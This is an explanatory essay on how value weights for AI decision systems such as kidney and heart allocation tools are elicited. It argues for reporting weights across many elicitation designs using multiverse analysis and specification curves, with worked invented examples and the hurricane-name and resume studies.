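# Reporting elicited value weights for AI systems across many reasonable designs: multiverse analysis and specification curves

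## What value weights are and how they are elicited

A value weight is a number that sets how much one consideration counts relative to the others when a computer system ranks or chooses between options. The United States already ranks candidates for donated lungs by a weighted score and is considering one for hearts, as Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Researchers have tried to learn similar weights for self-driving cars and food banks. Designers usually get the weights by asking people to judge cases and converting their judgments into numbers, a process decision analysts call elicitation.

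A system needs weights because its goals conflict. If one option does at least as well as the others on every goal, any sensible rule picks it regardless of the goals' relative importance, but such options are rare in organ allocation.

An invented tool for ranking patients for a donated kidney shows why weights are needed (all figures about it are also invented). It uses two attributes, meaning features of the options that people have to weigh: the years of life a patient would gain from the transplant, and the years the patient has already waited. Patient A would gain 15 years and has waited 2. Patient B would gain 6 and has waited 8. A would gain more years and B has waited longer, and no medical fact settles which difference matters more. Ranking on life-years alone, with waiting time used only to break ties, is still a trade-off, and an extreme one, because A would rank first by gaining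 just one month more than B, however long B had waited.

### The additive model

Analysts usually combine attributes by adding them up. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the UK's Government Analysis Function gives the additive model as the standard form:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option, such as a patient, and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The function vᵢ turns that level into a number between 0, for the worst level in the range shown, and 1, for the best. The weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. So wᵢ is how much V rises when an option moves from the worst level shown on attribute i to the best and nothing else changes.

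US committees have considered a weighted-sum score for allocating kidneys. SRTR (2022), the registry that supplies the transplant network with statistics, writes a candidate's score as a sum over attributes, where each attribute's rating is multiplied by its weight and by a modifier that depends on the donor. OPTN, the network that designs US allocation policy, explains in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022) that putting every attribute on a common scale allows attributes as different as blood type and waiting time to be added together.

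In the invented example, suppose the designers show life-years from 0 to 20 and waiting times from 0 to 10, and value rises in a straight line along both ranges. Patient A scores 15/20 = 0.75 on life-years and 2/10 = 0.20 on waiting. Patient B scores 0.30 and 0.80. With a weight of 0.60 on life-years and 0.40 on waiting, A's total is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.53 and B's is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.50, so A gets the kidney. With equal weights, A's total is 0.475 and B's is 0.55, so B gets it.

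| Weight on life-years (invented) | Weight on waiting | Score of A | Score of B | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 | A |
| 4/7, about 0.571 | 3/7, about 0.429 | 0.514 | 0.514 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.55 | B |

Patient A scores 0.45 higher than B on the life-years scale, and B scores 0.60 higher than A on the waiting scale. If w is the life-years weight, the totals are equal at the switching point, where 0.45w = 0.60(1 − w), which gives w = 0.60/1.05 = 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone with a weight of 0.60 would therefore give the kidney to A and someone with a weight of 0.55 would give it to B, though the two would probably struggle to put their disagreement into words.

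Adding up weighted scores is valid only under what the Government Analysis Function calls mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two attributes must not depend on the level of a third. A respondent who keeps answering "it depends" is a warning sign that this condition may not hold. People may well break it when they think about who should get a kidney. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twenty members of the public, ten of whom applied thresholds or other non-linear treatments to the patients' features. A threshold on a single attribute is compatible with adding, because vᵢ can be a curve or a step. But some interviewees ignored attributes to simplify a comparison, and if the attributes they ignore vary from case to case, no fixed set of weights will reproduce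 their choices.

### Weights, ranges and exchange rates

A weight of 0.60 on life-years shows how much someone cares about years of life only when it is reported with its range. The weight applies to the whole change from 0 to 20 years, so with a different range it would apply to a different change.

Unlike a weight, an exchange rate can be interpreted on its own. It is how much of one attribute is worth one unit of another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off similarly, as how much one objective must gain to make up for a lesser achievement on another. In the invented example with weights of 0.60 and 0.40, one year of life adds 0.60/20 = 0.03 to a patient's score and one year of waiting adds 0.40/10 = 0.04, so one year of life is worth 0.75 years of waiting.

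Now let the designers show life-years only from 0 to 10 and leave the waiting range alone. A respondent whose values have not changed still holds that a year of life is worth 0.75 years of waiting. Since both ranges now span ten years, the weights must stand in the ratio 0.75 to 1, and weights that add up to 1 in that ratio are 3/7 and 4/7, or about 0.43 and 0.57. Life-years have gone from the heavier attribute to the lighter one and nobody has changed their mind about anything. (Patient A's 15 years now lie beyond the top of the range. If the straight line simply continues, A gets 1.5 on that attribute and still beats B, as before.)

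If a range changes but the weights stay the same, the trade-off they imply between life and waiting changes. Equal weights on the original ranges make a year of life worth half a year of waiting, so B gets the kidney. With the shorter life-years range, equal weights make a year of life worth a full year of waiting, and A gets it instead. A would gain 9 more years of life than B, and B has waited 6 years longer, so A comes first whenever a year of life is worth more than two thirds of a year of waiting. This threshold holds for any pair of ranges, while the 4/7 threshold holds only for ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 10.

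Actual respondents do not adjust as fully as the arithmetic requires. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) describes two experiments that compared several ways of asking for weights. When people rated the importance of attributes directly, their weights failed to respond to the range at all. Methods that made them think about specific changes produced weights that did respond, though less than they should have. So anyone who compares weights from two surveys with different ranges should convert them to exchange rates first, and should not be surprised if some disagreement remains that has nothing to do with values. (With curved value functions the exchange rate also varies along the scale, and the analyst has to state the levels at which it applies.)

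### From judgments to weights

The simplest method is direct rating. Respondents score the importance of each attribute, and the analyst divides each score by the total. Someone who gives life-years 90 and waiting time 60 ends up with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The method is inexpensive and takes minutes, but the Government Analysis Function rejects it when respondents see only the attributes' names. Its guide uses safety as an example, because people will rate safety as very important even when the worst and best options hardly differ in how safe they are.

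Swing weighting fixes this by asking about the ranges directly. The respondent imagines an option at the worst level on everything, here a patient who would gain no years and has not waited. The respondent then says which single improvement from worst to best would matter most. That swing gets 100 points, and the respondent rates the others against it. A respondent who ranks the 20 years of life first and gives the 10 years of waiting 67 points again has weights of about 0.60 for life-years (100/167) and 0.40 for waiting (67/167). With the shorter life-years range, the same person should rank waiting first with 100 points and give life-years 75, which again gives weights of about 0.57 for waiting and 0.43 for life-years.

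Other methods ask people for comparisons instead of numbers. In the analytic hierarchy process, participants judge the relative importance of two attributes at a time, and the analyst derives weights from all the judgments. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the US transplant network, reports that the public gave its views on kidney and pancreas attributes this way in winter 2022. Comparing attributes by name seems to carry the same risk as rating them by name, unless participants keep the ranges in mind.

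Most research on AI systems uses paired choices between whole options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes how researchers collect many such choices, often without letting people decline to answer, and then fit a statistical model that reproduces the choices as closely as possible. A common model, Bradley–Terry, gives every option a positive score p and sets the probability of choosing a over b at p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with three imaginary patients. If 63 people in 100 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c, the best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. The fit is close but inexact because two free ratios have to account for three observed frequencies.

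To derive value weights from scores, the analyst makes the score depend on the attributes. One way is to set p(x) = exp(k·V(x)), where V is the additive model and k measures how reliably choices follow it. The probability of choosing A over B is then 1/(1 + exp(−k[V(A) − V(B)])). A computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. Each coefficient equals k·wᵢ, so dividing each one by their sum gives the weights. In the invented example, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40 and k = 10, the 0.03 gap between A and B means that respondents pick A only about 57% of the time. Freedman and colleagues found that their top profile scored more than four times as high as the next one, but they caution that this reflects how rarely anyone chose against it and does not mean that saving such a patient is four times as important.

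Paired choices can also narrow down one person's weights without a large sample. If a respondent chooses A over B, and answers without error, their life-years weight must exceed 4/7. Suppose the next invented pair is C, who gains 12 years and has waited 3, and D, who gains 8 and has waited 7. The switching point for that pair is 2/3, so choosing D means the weight is between 0.571 and 0.667. Zilberstein and colleagues apply this idea in six dimensions, with a procedure that picks each question based on earlier answers. Twenty-six people completed their survey on heart transplantation, after about 40 questions each on average. The largest mean weights were 0.37 for life-years gained per donor and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and the smallest was 0.04 for travel distance. The life-years weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across respondents, who therefore disagreed considerably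 about its importance. On ten further questions per person, the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. That is respectable for a linear model of moral judgment, but the sample was small and drawn from academic communities.

### The Moral Machine and the kidney studies

The best-known elicitation for a machine is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built to learn how the public expects self-driving cars to handle unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* draws on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car that could stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers computed how much it changed the probability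 that visitors spared a character, averaged over everything else in the scene. Being young rather than old raised that probability by 0.49. This is a difference in choice frequencies rather than a value weight in the additive sense, but it also shows which considerations influence people's choices most. Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers to know what the public expects, but did not hold that policymakers must follow it. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the questions produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally.

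Freedman and colleagues wanted to show that a survey could supply the weights used to prioritize patients in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. Committees set these weights, often ad hoc. The researchers asked 100 people which attributes a policy ought to consider, built eight patient profiles from the three most popular categories, and had 289 others judge all 28 pairs. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the profiles. This is only partly reassuring, because the algorithm used the weights only to break ties among solutions that already gave the maximum number of transplants. The invented tool has no such prior rule, and there a shift from 0.60 to 0.50 changes the order itself. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their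 weights in a real exchange.

All such surveys assume that asking once is enough. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in a later kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In ten sessions over two weeks, they asked the same people the same questions about who should receive a kidney, and some answers changed.

### Choices that come before the answers

Each of these studies depends on an elicitation design, which consists of the attributes, wording, option set and reference point used to present the question. Researchers must choose all four before they collect any responses.

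The attributes differ even between studies of the same organ. Freedman and colleagues described patients by age, drinking and history of skin cancer. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports that Boerstler and colleagues, in the simpler of their two studies, used dependents, decades of life gained, drinking and crimes committed. *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021), an article on the medical news site Healio, lists the ten attributes that the US kidney committee had selected by then, including waiting time, blood group match and distance to the donor hospital. Drinking is the only attribute that the two studies share, and the committee's list omits it. Zilberstein and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which patient should come first. They ask instead about results for the whole system, such as average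 life-years gained and the share of disadvantaged patients who receive a heart.

Wording covers how the question and the levels are written. The heart survey shows survival on the waiting list both as a percentage and as a number of deaths per year; another team might have shown only one. The option set is the alternatives and answers a respondent may choose from. Freedman and colleagues required a choice between the two patients, while Zilberstein and colleagues also allowed "too close to call". If a respondent's weight is near 4/7, only that added answer accurately reports their view of the choice between A and B. The reference point is the state from which outcomes appear as gains or losses. The heart survey has a column of changes from option A to option B, which makes A the baseline. In the kidney example, a survey could describe patient B as gaining 6 years with the transplant or as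 losing 6 years without it.

Respondents rarely make these choices. In academic studies the researchers make them, sometimes with expert help. Zilberstein and colleagues, for example, chose their six objectives with clinicians. In US kidney policy, committees chose the attributes before the public compared them, and according to SRTR, a workgroup and the committees set the weights for the simulated policies. Freedman and colleagues, unusually, let participants propose the attributes, but the researchers decided how many to keep and which two levels of each to show. They also gave age as an example in the instructions, and acknowledge that this probably helped make it the most common answer.

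A designer who runs one survey gets one set of weights. If another competent team had chosen the attributes, the wording, the permitted answers or the starting point, the weight on life-years might have been on the other side of 4/7, and the kidney would have gone to the other patient. Should designers report the weights from one design, or the weights from many reasonable designs?

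## Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Social scientists have a similar problem with data analysis, and since about 2015 some of them have dealt with it by reporting the results of many analyses. Before a psychologist can test a hypothesis, she must decide which participants to exclude, how to group the answers and which statistical model to fit. Several options are usually defensible at each step, yet most articles give the result of a single combination. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites projects in which many research teams independently analysed the same data to answer the same question and reached different answers, which can happen even if no team made a mistake.

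Multiverse analysis and the specification curve both involve running every reasonable analysis and publishing all the results.

### Multiverse analysis

Linde and colleagues take their definition of multiverse analysis from a 2016 article by Steegen and colleagues, who start from the observation that researchers partly construct their data. Researchers have to process questionnaire answers in several steps before analyzing them, and different steps turn the same answers into different data sets. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the decisions that could have gone another way, finds legitimate alternatives for each, forms every combination, discards those that make no sense, and runs the analysis once for each remaining combination.

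Steegen and colleagues tried this on two studies that Kristina Durante and two co-authors had published in 2013. Durante's team asked 275 women, and later another 502, about their menstrual cycles, their relationships and their religious beliefs, and added political questions the second time. They reported that single women were less religious at high fertility and that women in relationships were more so. The p-value for this pattern was .012 in Study 1 and .004 in Study 2. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if no effect exists. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below .05.)

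Turning the questionnaires into those numbers required five processing choices. Steegen and colleagues looked for alternatives to each choice that the original team would probably have accepted, drawing where possible on other papers by Durante and her collaborators.

| Processing choice | Options | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (originally days 7–14 and 17–25) | 5 |
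| Next period | Predict its date from the cycle length computed from the last two periods, from the length the woman reported, or (Study 2 only) from the date she expected | 2 in Study 1, 3 in Study 2 |
| Relationship status | Treat women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, treat them as being in a relationship, or leave them out | 3 |
| Irregular cycles | Keep everyone, or exclude women by computed or by reported cycle length | 3 |
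| Certainty about dates | Keep everyone, or exclude women who were unsure when their periods began | 2 |

In Study 1 this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but some are inconsistent. An analyst who excludes women by their computed cycle length but predicts their next period from the reported length uses two different cycle lengths for the same woman. That pairing accounts for 5 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 30 combinations, and the reverse pairing accounts for another 30. Removing the inconsistent combinations leaves 120 in Study 1 and 210 of 270 in Study 2.

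For religiosity in Study 1, only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result, and the published analysis was one of them. If no effect existed, about 6 of the 120 would be significant on average, so 7 is little evidence of one. All 120 analyses use data from the same women and tend to agree, so the count could differ substantially from 6 by chance. Steegen and colleagues concluded that the finding was too fragile to take seriously. Study 2 was harder to judge, because 88 of its 210 combinations, or 42%, were significant for religiosity. The share was 8% for attitudes to fiscal policy, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting preferences and 57% for preferences about campaign donations.

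The count "88 of 210" doesn't identify the 88 combinations, so Steegen and colleagues printed a grid with one cell for each combination. The columns give the codings of relationship status and fertility, the rows give the other three choices, and each cell contains a p-value, shaded gray if it is below .05. If a choice matters, changing it turns whole blocks of cells from gray to white. In the religiosity grid for Study 2, most cells are white where the ambiguous women are counted as being in a relationship. Where they are counted as single or excluded, the result depends on the fertility coding. It is nearly always significant with the original coding or a similar one, and mostly not significant with a coding that compares days 9–17 with the rest of the cycle. The exclusion rules and the prediction of the next period make little difference. The grids for voting and donations have no such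 pattern, and changing any of the five choices can change whether the result is significant.

Steegen and colleagues treat a wide spread of results as a problem to fix, and call the fix "deflating" the multiverse. One way to do this is to measure better. If the questionnaire had asked about relationships more precisely, relationship status would have needed one coding instead of three, which alone would have cut the multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations. The other way is to improve the theory. With a precise account of which days are fertile, researchers could discard most of the fertility codings. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, stops them from choosing the analysis with the most pleasing result, but it does not deflate the multiverse. They still report only one analysis, so readers cannot tell what results the others would have given.

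Multiverse analysis requires judgment about which options are reasonable, as Steegen and colleagues acknowledge. They advise including every plausible option, not just the most plausible ones. But if one option is clearly the most appropriate, the variation across the others is uninformative. They offer no formal test of the whole set, though they suggest averaging all the p-values. They interpret this average as the p-value of a hypothetical preregistered study that picked its combination of options at random.

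### The specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, make a similar complaint about selective reporting and add that researchers have a motive, because they want a result that tells a publishable story. A specification, in their usage, is one complete way of turning a hypothesis into a statistical test. They would have researchers report every specification that meets three criteria:

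1. It is consistent with the underlying theory.
2. The researcher expects it to be statistically valid.
3. It is not redundant with another specification in the set.

The third criterion keeps near-duplicate analyses out of the set. An analyst might replace a variable x with log(x + 1) or with log(x + 1.1). Both are valid, but the results will be practically identical, so including both would count the same idea twice. The second criterion means that no one has to run an analysis they believe to be wrong. Experts will still disagree about what belongs in the set, and Simonsohn and colleagues do not think a procedure could or should settle that disagreement.

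Their main example is a 2014 article in which Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, supposedly because people find the names less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal then published four letters from critics, who disagreed about how to analyze the data. In two letters, critics objected to including storms with more than 100 deaths. Critics in another wanted to add an interaction involving property damage to the model, and those in the fourth wanted to remove property damage altogether.

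Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions in the original analysis: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, what to control for, which regression model to fit, and which statistical pattern would count as support for the hypothesis. Each had several reasonable answers. For outliers alone they used six rules, from keeping every storm to dropping the five most extreme. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications in the 2015 version of the study. (When a set is too large to run in full, they recommend drawing a few thousand specifications at random.)

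Simonsohn and colleagues deliberately kept the data source fixed. They could have more than doubled the sample by including tropical storms weaker than hurricanes, which also have names and kill people. They thought this would be a sensible check, but left it out because most researchers cannot extend their data so easily.

A specification curve plots the results in two panels. In the top panel, each dot is an estimate, and the dots run from lowest to highest. In the hurricane example, each estimate is the number of additional deaths when a hurricane has a feminine name. The bottom panel has one row for each option, and marks directly below each estimate show which options produced it. If an option's marks cluster at the left or right end of its row, that option tends to give low or high estimates.

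Estimates belong on one curve only if they have the same unit. Some specifications used an 11-point scale for how feminine a name was, and others used only two categories, male and female. Simonsohn and colleagues converted the estimates from both into the difference in predicted deaths between an average female name and an average male name.

The estimates ranged from 1 death fewer to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, as Jung's team predicted, but only 37 of those were significant. Only odd combinations of options gave a negative estimate, so someone who wanted to claim that feminine names save lives would have had to search for one. The positive claim is also weak, because even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of property damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the result nonsignificant. A reader can therefore judge the finding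 without taking sides between Jung's team and the letter writers.

### Testing the whole curve

It is not obvious whether 37 significant results out of 1,728 is many or few. The usual formulas do not help, because all the specifications use the same storms and many are nearly alike. Simonsohn and colleagues instead work out what the curve would look like if names had no effect, using a permutation test:

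1. Run every specification on the real data and summarize the curve in one number, such as the count of significant results.
2. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes. The storms keep their deaths, damage and dates, but any remaining link between names and deaths is an accident.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the same number.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose number is at least as extreme as the real one.

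In 425 of the 500 shuffles, the randomly assigned names produced at least 37 significant results, the number the real names produced, so p = 425/500 = .85. The count for each shuffle covers significant results with whichever sign most of its estimates had, so shuffles in which masculine names look deadlier can count too.

Simonsohn and colleagues also tested two other summary numbers, the median estimate and the share of estimates with the same sign. They applied all three to a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented resumes under distinctively Black names or other names. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found that applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks and benefited less from a better resume. For each finding, two regression models, three samples (everyone, men, women) and fifteen definitions of resume quality gave 90 specifications.

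| Finding | Median effect | Estimates with predicted sign | Significant, with predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names, more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
| Black names, fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| Black names, less benefit from a better resume | 2.0 percentage points less (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

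In the column on signs, the agreement among 99% of the hurricane estimates is weak evidence, because when chance pushes one specification above zero, it pushes most of its near-copies above zero too. All 90 estimates in the resume study had the predicted sign, but in about a quarter of its shuffled data sets, all 90 also shared a sign, whether positive or negative. (The p-value is .125 because Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half.) The first resume finding is convincing because of the size of the median effect and the number of significant results.

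A permutation test requires that any storm could have received any name. When the variable was not randomly assigned, Simonsohn and colleagues use the bootstrap, which builds artificial data sets by drawing cases from the real one with replacement. The cases must be drawn from data in which the effect is absent. For a regression, an analyst can remove the effect by subtracting the estimated effect from every outcome before drawing.

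The joint test can still work when some specifications are bad. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson show this in the journal version of *Specification curve analysis* (2020), using simulated data in which the true effect was zero. They ran five Poisson regressions, which model counts and did not fit these data, and each wrongly found an effect more than 40% of the time. A bootstrapped test of all five together did so only about 5% of the time, as it should. Of the three real findings they tested, they judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all, as they had in the working paper.

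### How the methods differ and who uses them

In practice the two methods overlap so much that Linde and colleagues call both of them, and several related methods, "multiverse analysis". Some of the related methods are older, such as extreme bounds analysis, which Leamer proposed in 1983. Under its criterion, a relationship was robust only if it was significant in every model. Others summarize the results differently. Vibration analysis, for instance, divides the largest estimate by the smallest.

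FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from a network for training in open research, distinguishes the two methods by their graphics. Specification curve analysis uses a sorted curve, while multiverse analysis uses a histogram and a grid of tiles. In the original articles, Steegen and colleagues varied only how they processed the data, though they suggested that others could also vary the statistical model, while Simonsohn and colleagues varied both. Only Simonsohn and colleagues included a joint test and an explicit rule against redundant specifications. For value weights, the curve has the advantage of showing sizes. A designer needs to know how much a year of life counts, and a grid of p-values shows only which analyses found some effect.

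Linde and colleagues recently applied multiverse analysis to a study by Chan and Rauchfleisch of how much news outlets around the world write about China. The original study covered about 1.5 million articles from 61 outlets and found more coverage in countries that trade more with China. Its coefficient was 0.25 (95% credible interval 0.15 to 0.34), so one extra unit of log trade goes with about 28% more coverage, since e^0.25 is about 1.28. Linde and colleagues varied six decisions, among them which keywords identify an article about China, how many keywords it must contain, and which statistical model to fit. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, and most but not all of the intervals excluded zero. The certainty of the finding therefore depended partly on choices that another team could have made differently.

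Linde and colleagues describe multiverse analysis as marginal in the social sciences and rare in computational social science, where they believe the need is greatest. They note that one team found 37 different dictionaries for measuring the sentiment of news articles, and that switching dictionaries could reverse a finding. They attribute the method's rarity to the computing time each extra combination takes and to a mistaken belief that the code is hard to write. As a compromise, they propose a "mini-multiverse" limited to the most important combinations. Because researchers could choose combinations that favor a preferred answer, they want the list to be preregistered.

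### Applying the methods to value weights

For value weights, a specification is one complete combination of an elicitation design and a method of analysis, and it yields one set of weights.

| Part of the method | Hurricane study | Kidney tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | Records of storms and deaths | Answers that people gave under one elicitation design |
| Choice | Outlier rule, measure of femininity, regression model | Attributes, wording, option set, reference point, method of analysis |
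| Estimate | Additional deaths with a feminine name | Years of waiting that one year of life is worth |
| Conclusion | Whether feminine names go with more deaths | Whether patient A or patient B comes first |

Simonsohn and colleagues could run 1,728 specifications on a single set of records, but a designer who changes the wording of a question has to ask people the new question, because the old answers don't show how people would have responded to it. A multiverse of elicitation designs is therefore more expensive, because it varies how researchers collect the data, which the hurricane study kept fixed.

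A small invented multiverse for the kidney tool shows how to count specifications. Suppose the designers give waiting time in months or years, describe patient B as gaining 6 years with the transplant or losing 6 without it, and do or do not let respondents answer that two patients are tied. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs. The designers can analyze a tie by counting it as half a choice for each patient or by dropping it. That would give 16 specifications, but the two analyses are identical for the four designs that do not allow ties. Removing the 4 duplicates leaves 12 specifications, so the designers would have to collect answers under 8 designs to get 12 results.

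The estimates should be exchange rates for the same reason that Simonsohn and colleagues converted everything into deaths. On a curve of raw weights, the invented respondent whose life-years weight fell from 0.60 to about 0.43 when the range changed would appear as two distant points. A reader would think the two designs had measured different values, although the respondent's values are the same in both. On a curve of exchange rates, both points are at 0.75.

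The useful horizontal line on such a curve is at 0.67, the exchange rate at which patients A and B tie, rather than at zero. If one design gave a rate of 0.75 and another gave 0.95, both would put A first. A design that gave 0.60 would put B first, even though 0.60 is closer to 0.75 than 0.95 is.

The joint test also needs a new null hypothesis. The usual null of no effect is plausible when the question is whether hurricanes' names affect deaths, but hardly anyone doubts that years of life should count for something in allocating kidneys. A more useful null is that there is no design effect, meaning that changing an element of the elicitation design does not change the weights. If researchers assign respondents to designs at random and estimate an exchange rate for each respondent, they can adapt the permutation test. They compute the average rate under each design and the gap between the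 highest and lowest averages. They then shuffle the design labels among the respondents and recompute the gap, several hundred times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it. A weakness of the test is that it assumes the individual rates would have the same distribution under every design if there were no design effect. A design that made answers more erratic without moving the average would violate that assumption.

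It is unclear whether anyone has carried out a full multiverse of this kind for an AI system. The cases that Steegen, Simonsohn, Linde and their colleagues work through come from psychology, economics and computational social science, and none involves eliciting values for a machine. This is only weak evidence that no one has done it, since articles that introduce or promote a method do not list all its uses. Among the transplant studies, Freedman and colleagues and Zilberstein and colleagues each fitted their weights to answers from a single survey design.

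### The argument for reporting many designs

The case for carrying the practice over to value weights has five premises:

1. Reasonable elicitation designs give materially different weights.
2. No single design is clearly the best.
3. The designs bear on the same question.
4. People who see the result of only one design cannot tell how much it depends on that design.
5. What they would learn from the other results is worth the cost of obtaining them.

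If all five premises are true, designers should report the weights from many reasonable designs. Later sections test the premises, which could easily hold for one tool and fail for another.

In the first premise, "materially" means by enough to change what the system does. In the kidney exchange that Freedman and colleagues studied, weights only break ties, so designs could disagree a good deal without much consequence. The invented tool's weights do more than break ties, so the same disagreement could matter more. If the first premise is false, one design is enough, but it is hard to know that it is false before trying at least a few.

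The second premise limits which designs can be included. The Government Analysis Function objects to rating attributes by name alone, which is a reason to exclude designs that do so. A difference between their weights and those from swing weighting would reflect a faulty method more than uncertainty over values, so including them would make the weights look less certain than they are. Steegen and colleagues would add that if the spread comes from a badly worded question, the designers should fix the question.

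Simonsohn and colleagues give a reason to be careful about the third premise. They observe that adding a control variable often substantially changes what an estimated effect means, and they intend the curve for arbitrary choices, not for disagreements about theory. Elicitation designs can also differ in what they measure. Asking which of two patients should get a kidney may measure something different from asking how many life-years the whole system should produce. If so, the designers should publish both results, but not as two estimates of one quantity.

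The fourth premise is better supported for elicitation than for data analysis. A skeptic who has the hurricane records can quickly run another regression, but the answers Freedman's respondents gave don't show what they would have answered if the survey had allowed ties. Only the designers, or someone willing to run a new survey, can supply that information.

The same fact weakens the fifth premise, because the extra results require people as well as computing time. Repeating Freedman and colleagues' survey of 289 people for each of the eight invented designs would require 2,312 people.

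## How the design of an elicitation changes the weights

Reporting many designs is worthwhile only if reasonable designs give materially different weights. For the invented kidney tool, a small difference can be material. If choices follow the additive model with k = 10, a life-years weight of 0.60, which puts patient A first, corresponds to 57% of respondents choosing A, and the switching point of 4/7 corresponds to 50%. A design change that moves about 7 respondents in 100 from A to B would therefore tie the two patients, and a larger shift would give B the kidney.

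The cleanest way to measure a design effect is to randomly assign respondents to two versions of a survey that differ in only one element. Few studies of moral judgment or AI do exactly this. Some change several elements at once, some compare different groups of people, and many measure the share of people who choose an option, which is related to a weight but not the same thing.

### Attributes

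People tend to give a consideration more total weight when it is split into several attributes. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988). They asked people to weight the same three objectives, described using three to six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received more weight under several weighting methods, although the size of the effect depended on the method.

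Under the additive model, splitting an attribute should not change its total weight. Suppose the designers of the kidney tool replace waiting time with two attributes, years on dialysis and years on the waiting list before dialysis. A respondent who gave waiting time a weight of 0.40 should divide that 0.40 between the two parts and leave life-years at 0.60. People don't do this, possibly because they start by sharing the weight evenly among the attributes they see and then adjust too little. Someone who shared it evenly and made no adjustment would give waiting a total weight of 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it.

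A much smaller change would matter here. If the split raised the total weight on waiting from 0.40 to 0.50 (again an invented figure), B would get the kidney, provided each patient scored the same on both parts as they had on waiting as a whole. The weight would have risen only because the designers described waiting in more detail, not because anyone decided that it should count for more. They might have done so because the committee included a dialysis specialist.

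Leaving an attribute out can also change the weights, because respondents may infer it from the attributes they see. Freedman and colleagues, for example, gave each patient's age but not how many years the patient would gain from a transplant. A respondent who chose the younger patient may have cared about youth itself, or may have assumed that the younger patient would live longer with the kidney. The fitted weight on age reflects both reasons. If the designers then used that weight in a tool that also scored life-years, the tool would count the expected years twice. An experiment could measure this effect by showing life-years to half the respondents and comparing the two groups' weights on age. Until someone runs one for organ allocation, we can only guess how large the effect is there.

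### Ranges and reference points

People adjust their weights too little when designers change an attribute's range. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported this in 1993 in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, and Gregory Fischer found the same in the 1995 experiments on range sensitivity.

The error also affects the exchange rate. If the designers show life-years from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 20, the life-years weight should rise from 0.60 to 0.75 for the invented respondent who values a year of life at 0.75 years of waiting.

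| How far the respondent adjusts (invented) | Life-years weight | Years of waiting that a year of life is worth | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0.75 | 0.75 | A |
| Halfway | 0.675 | 0.52 | B |
| Not at all | 0.60 | 0.375 | B |

A stays first only if the weight reaches 8/11 (about 0.727), which is 85% of the full adjustment. Converting the weights to exchange rates can't remove this error, because the respondent's answers were already inconsistent.

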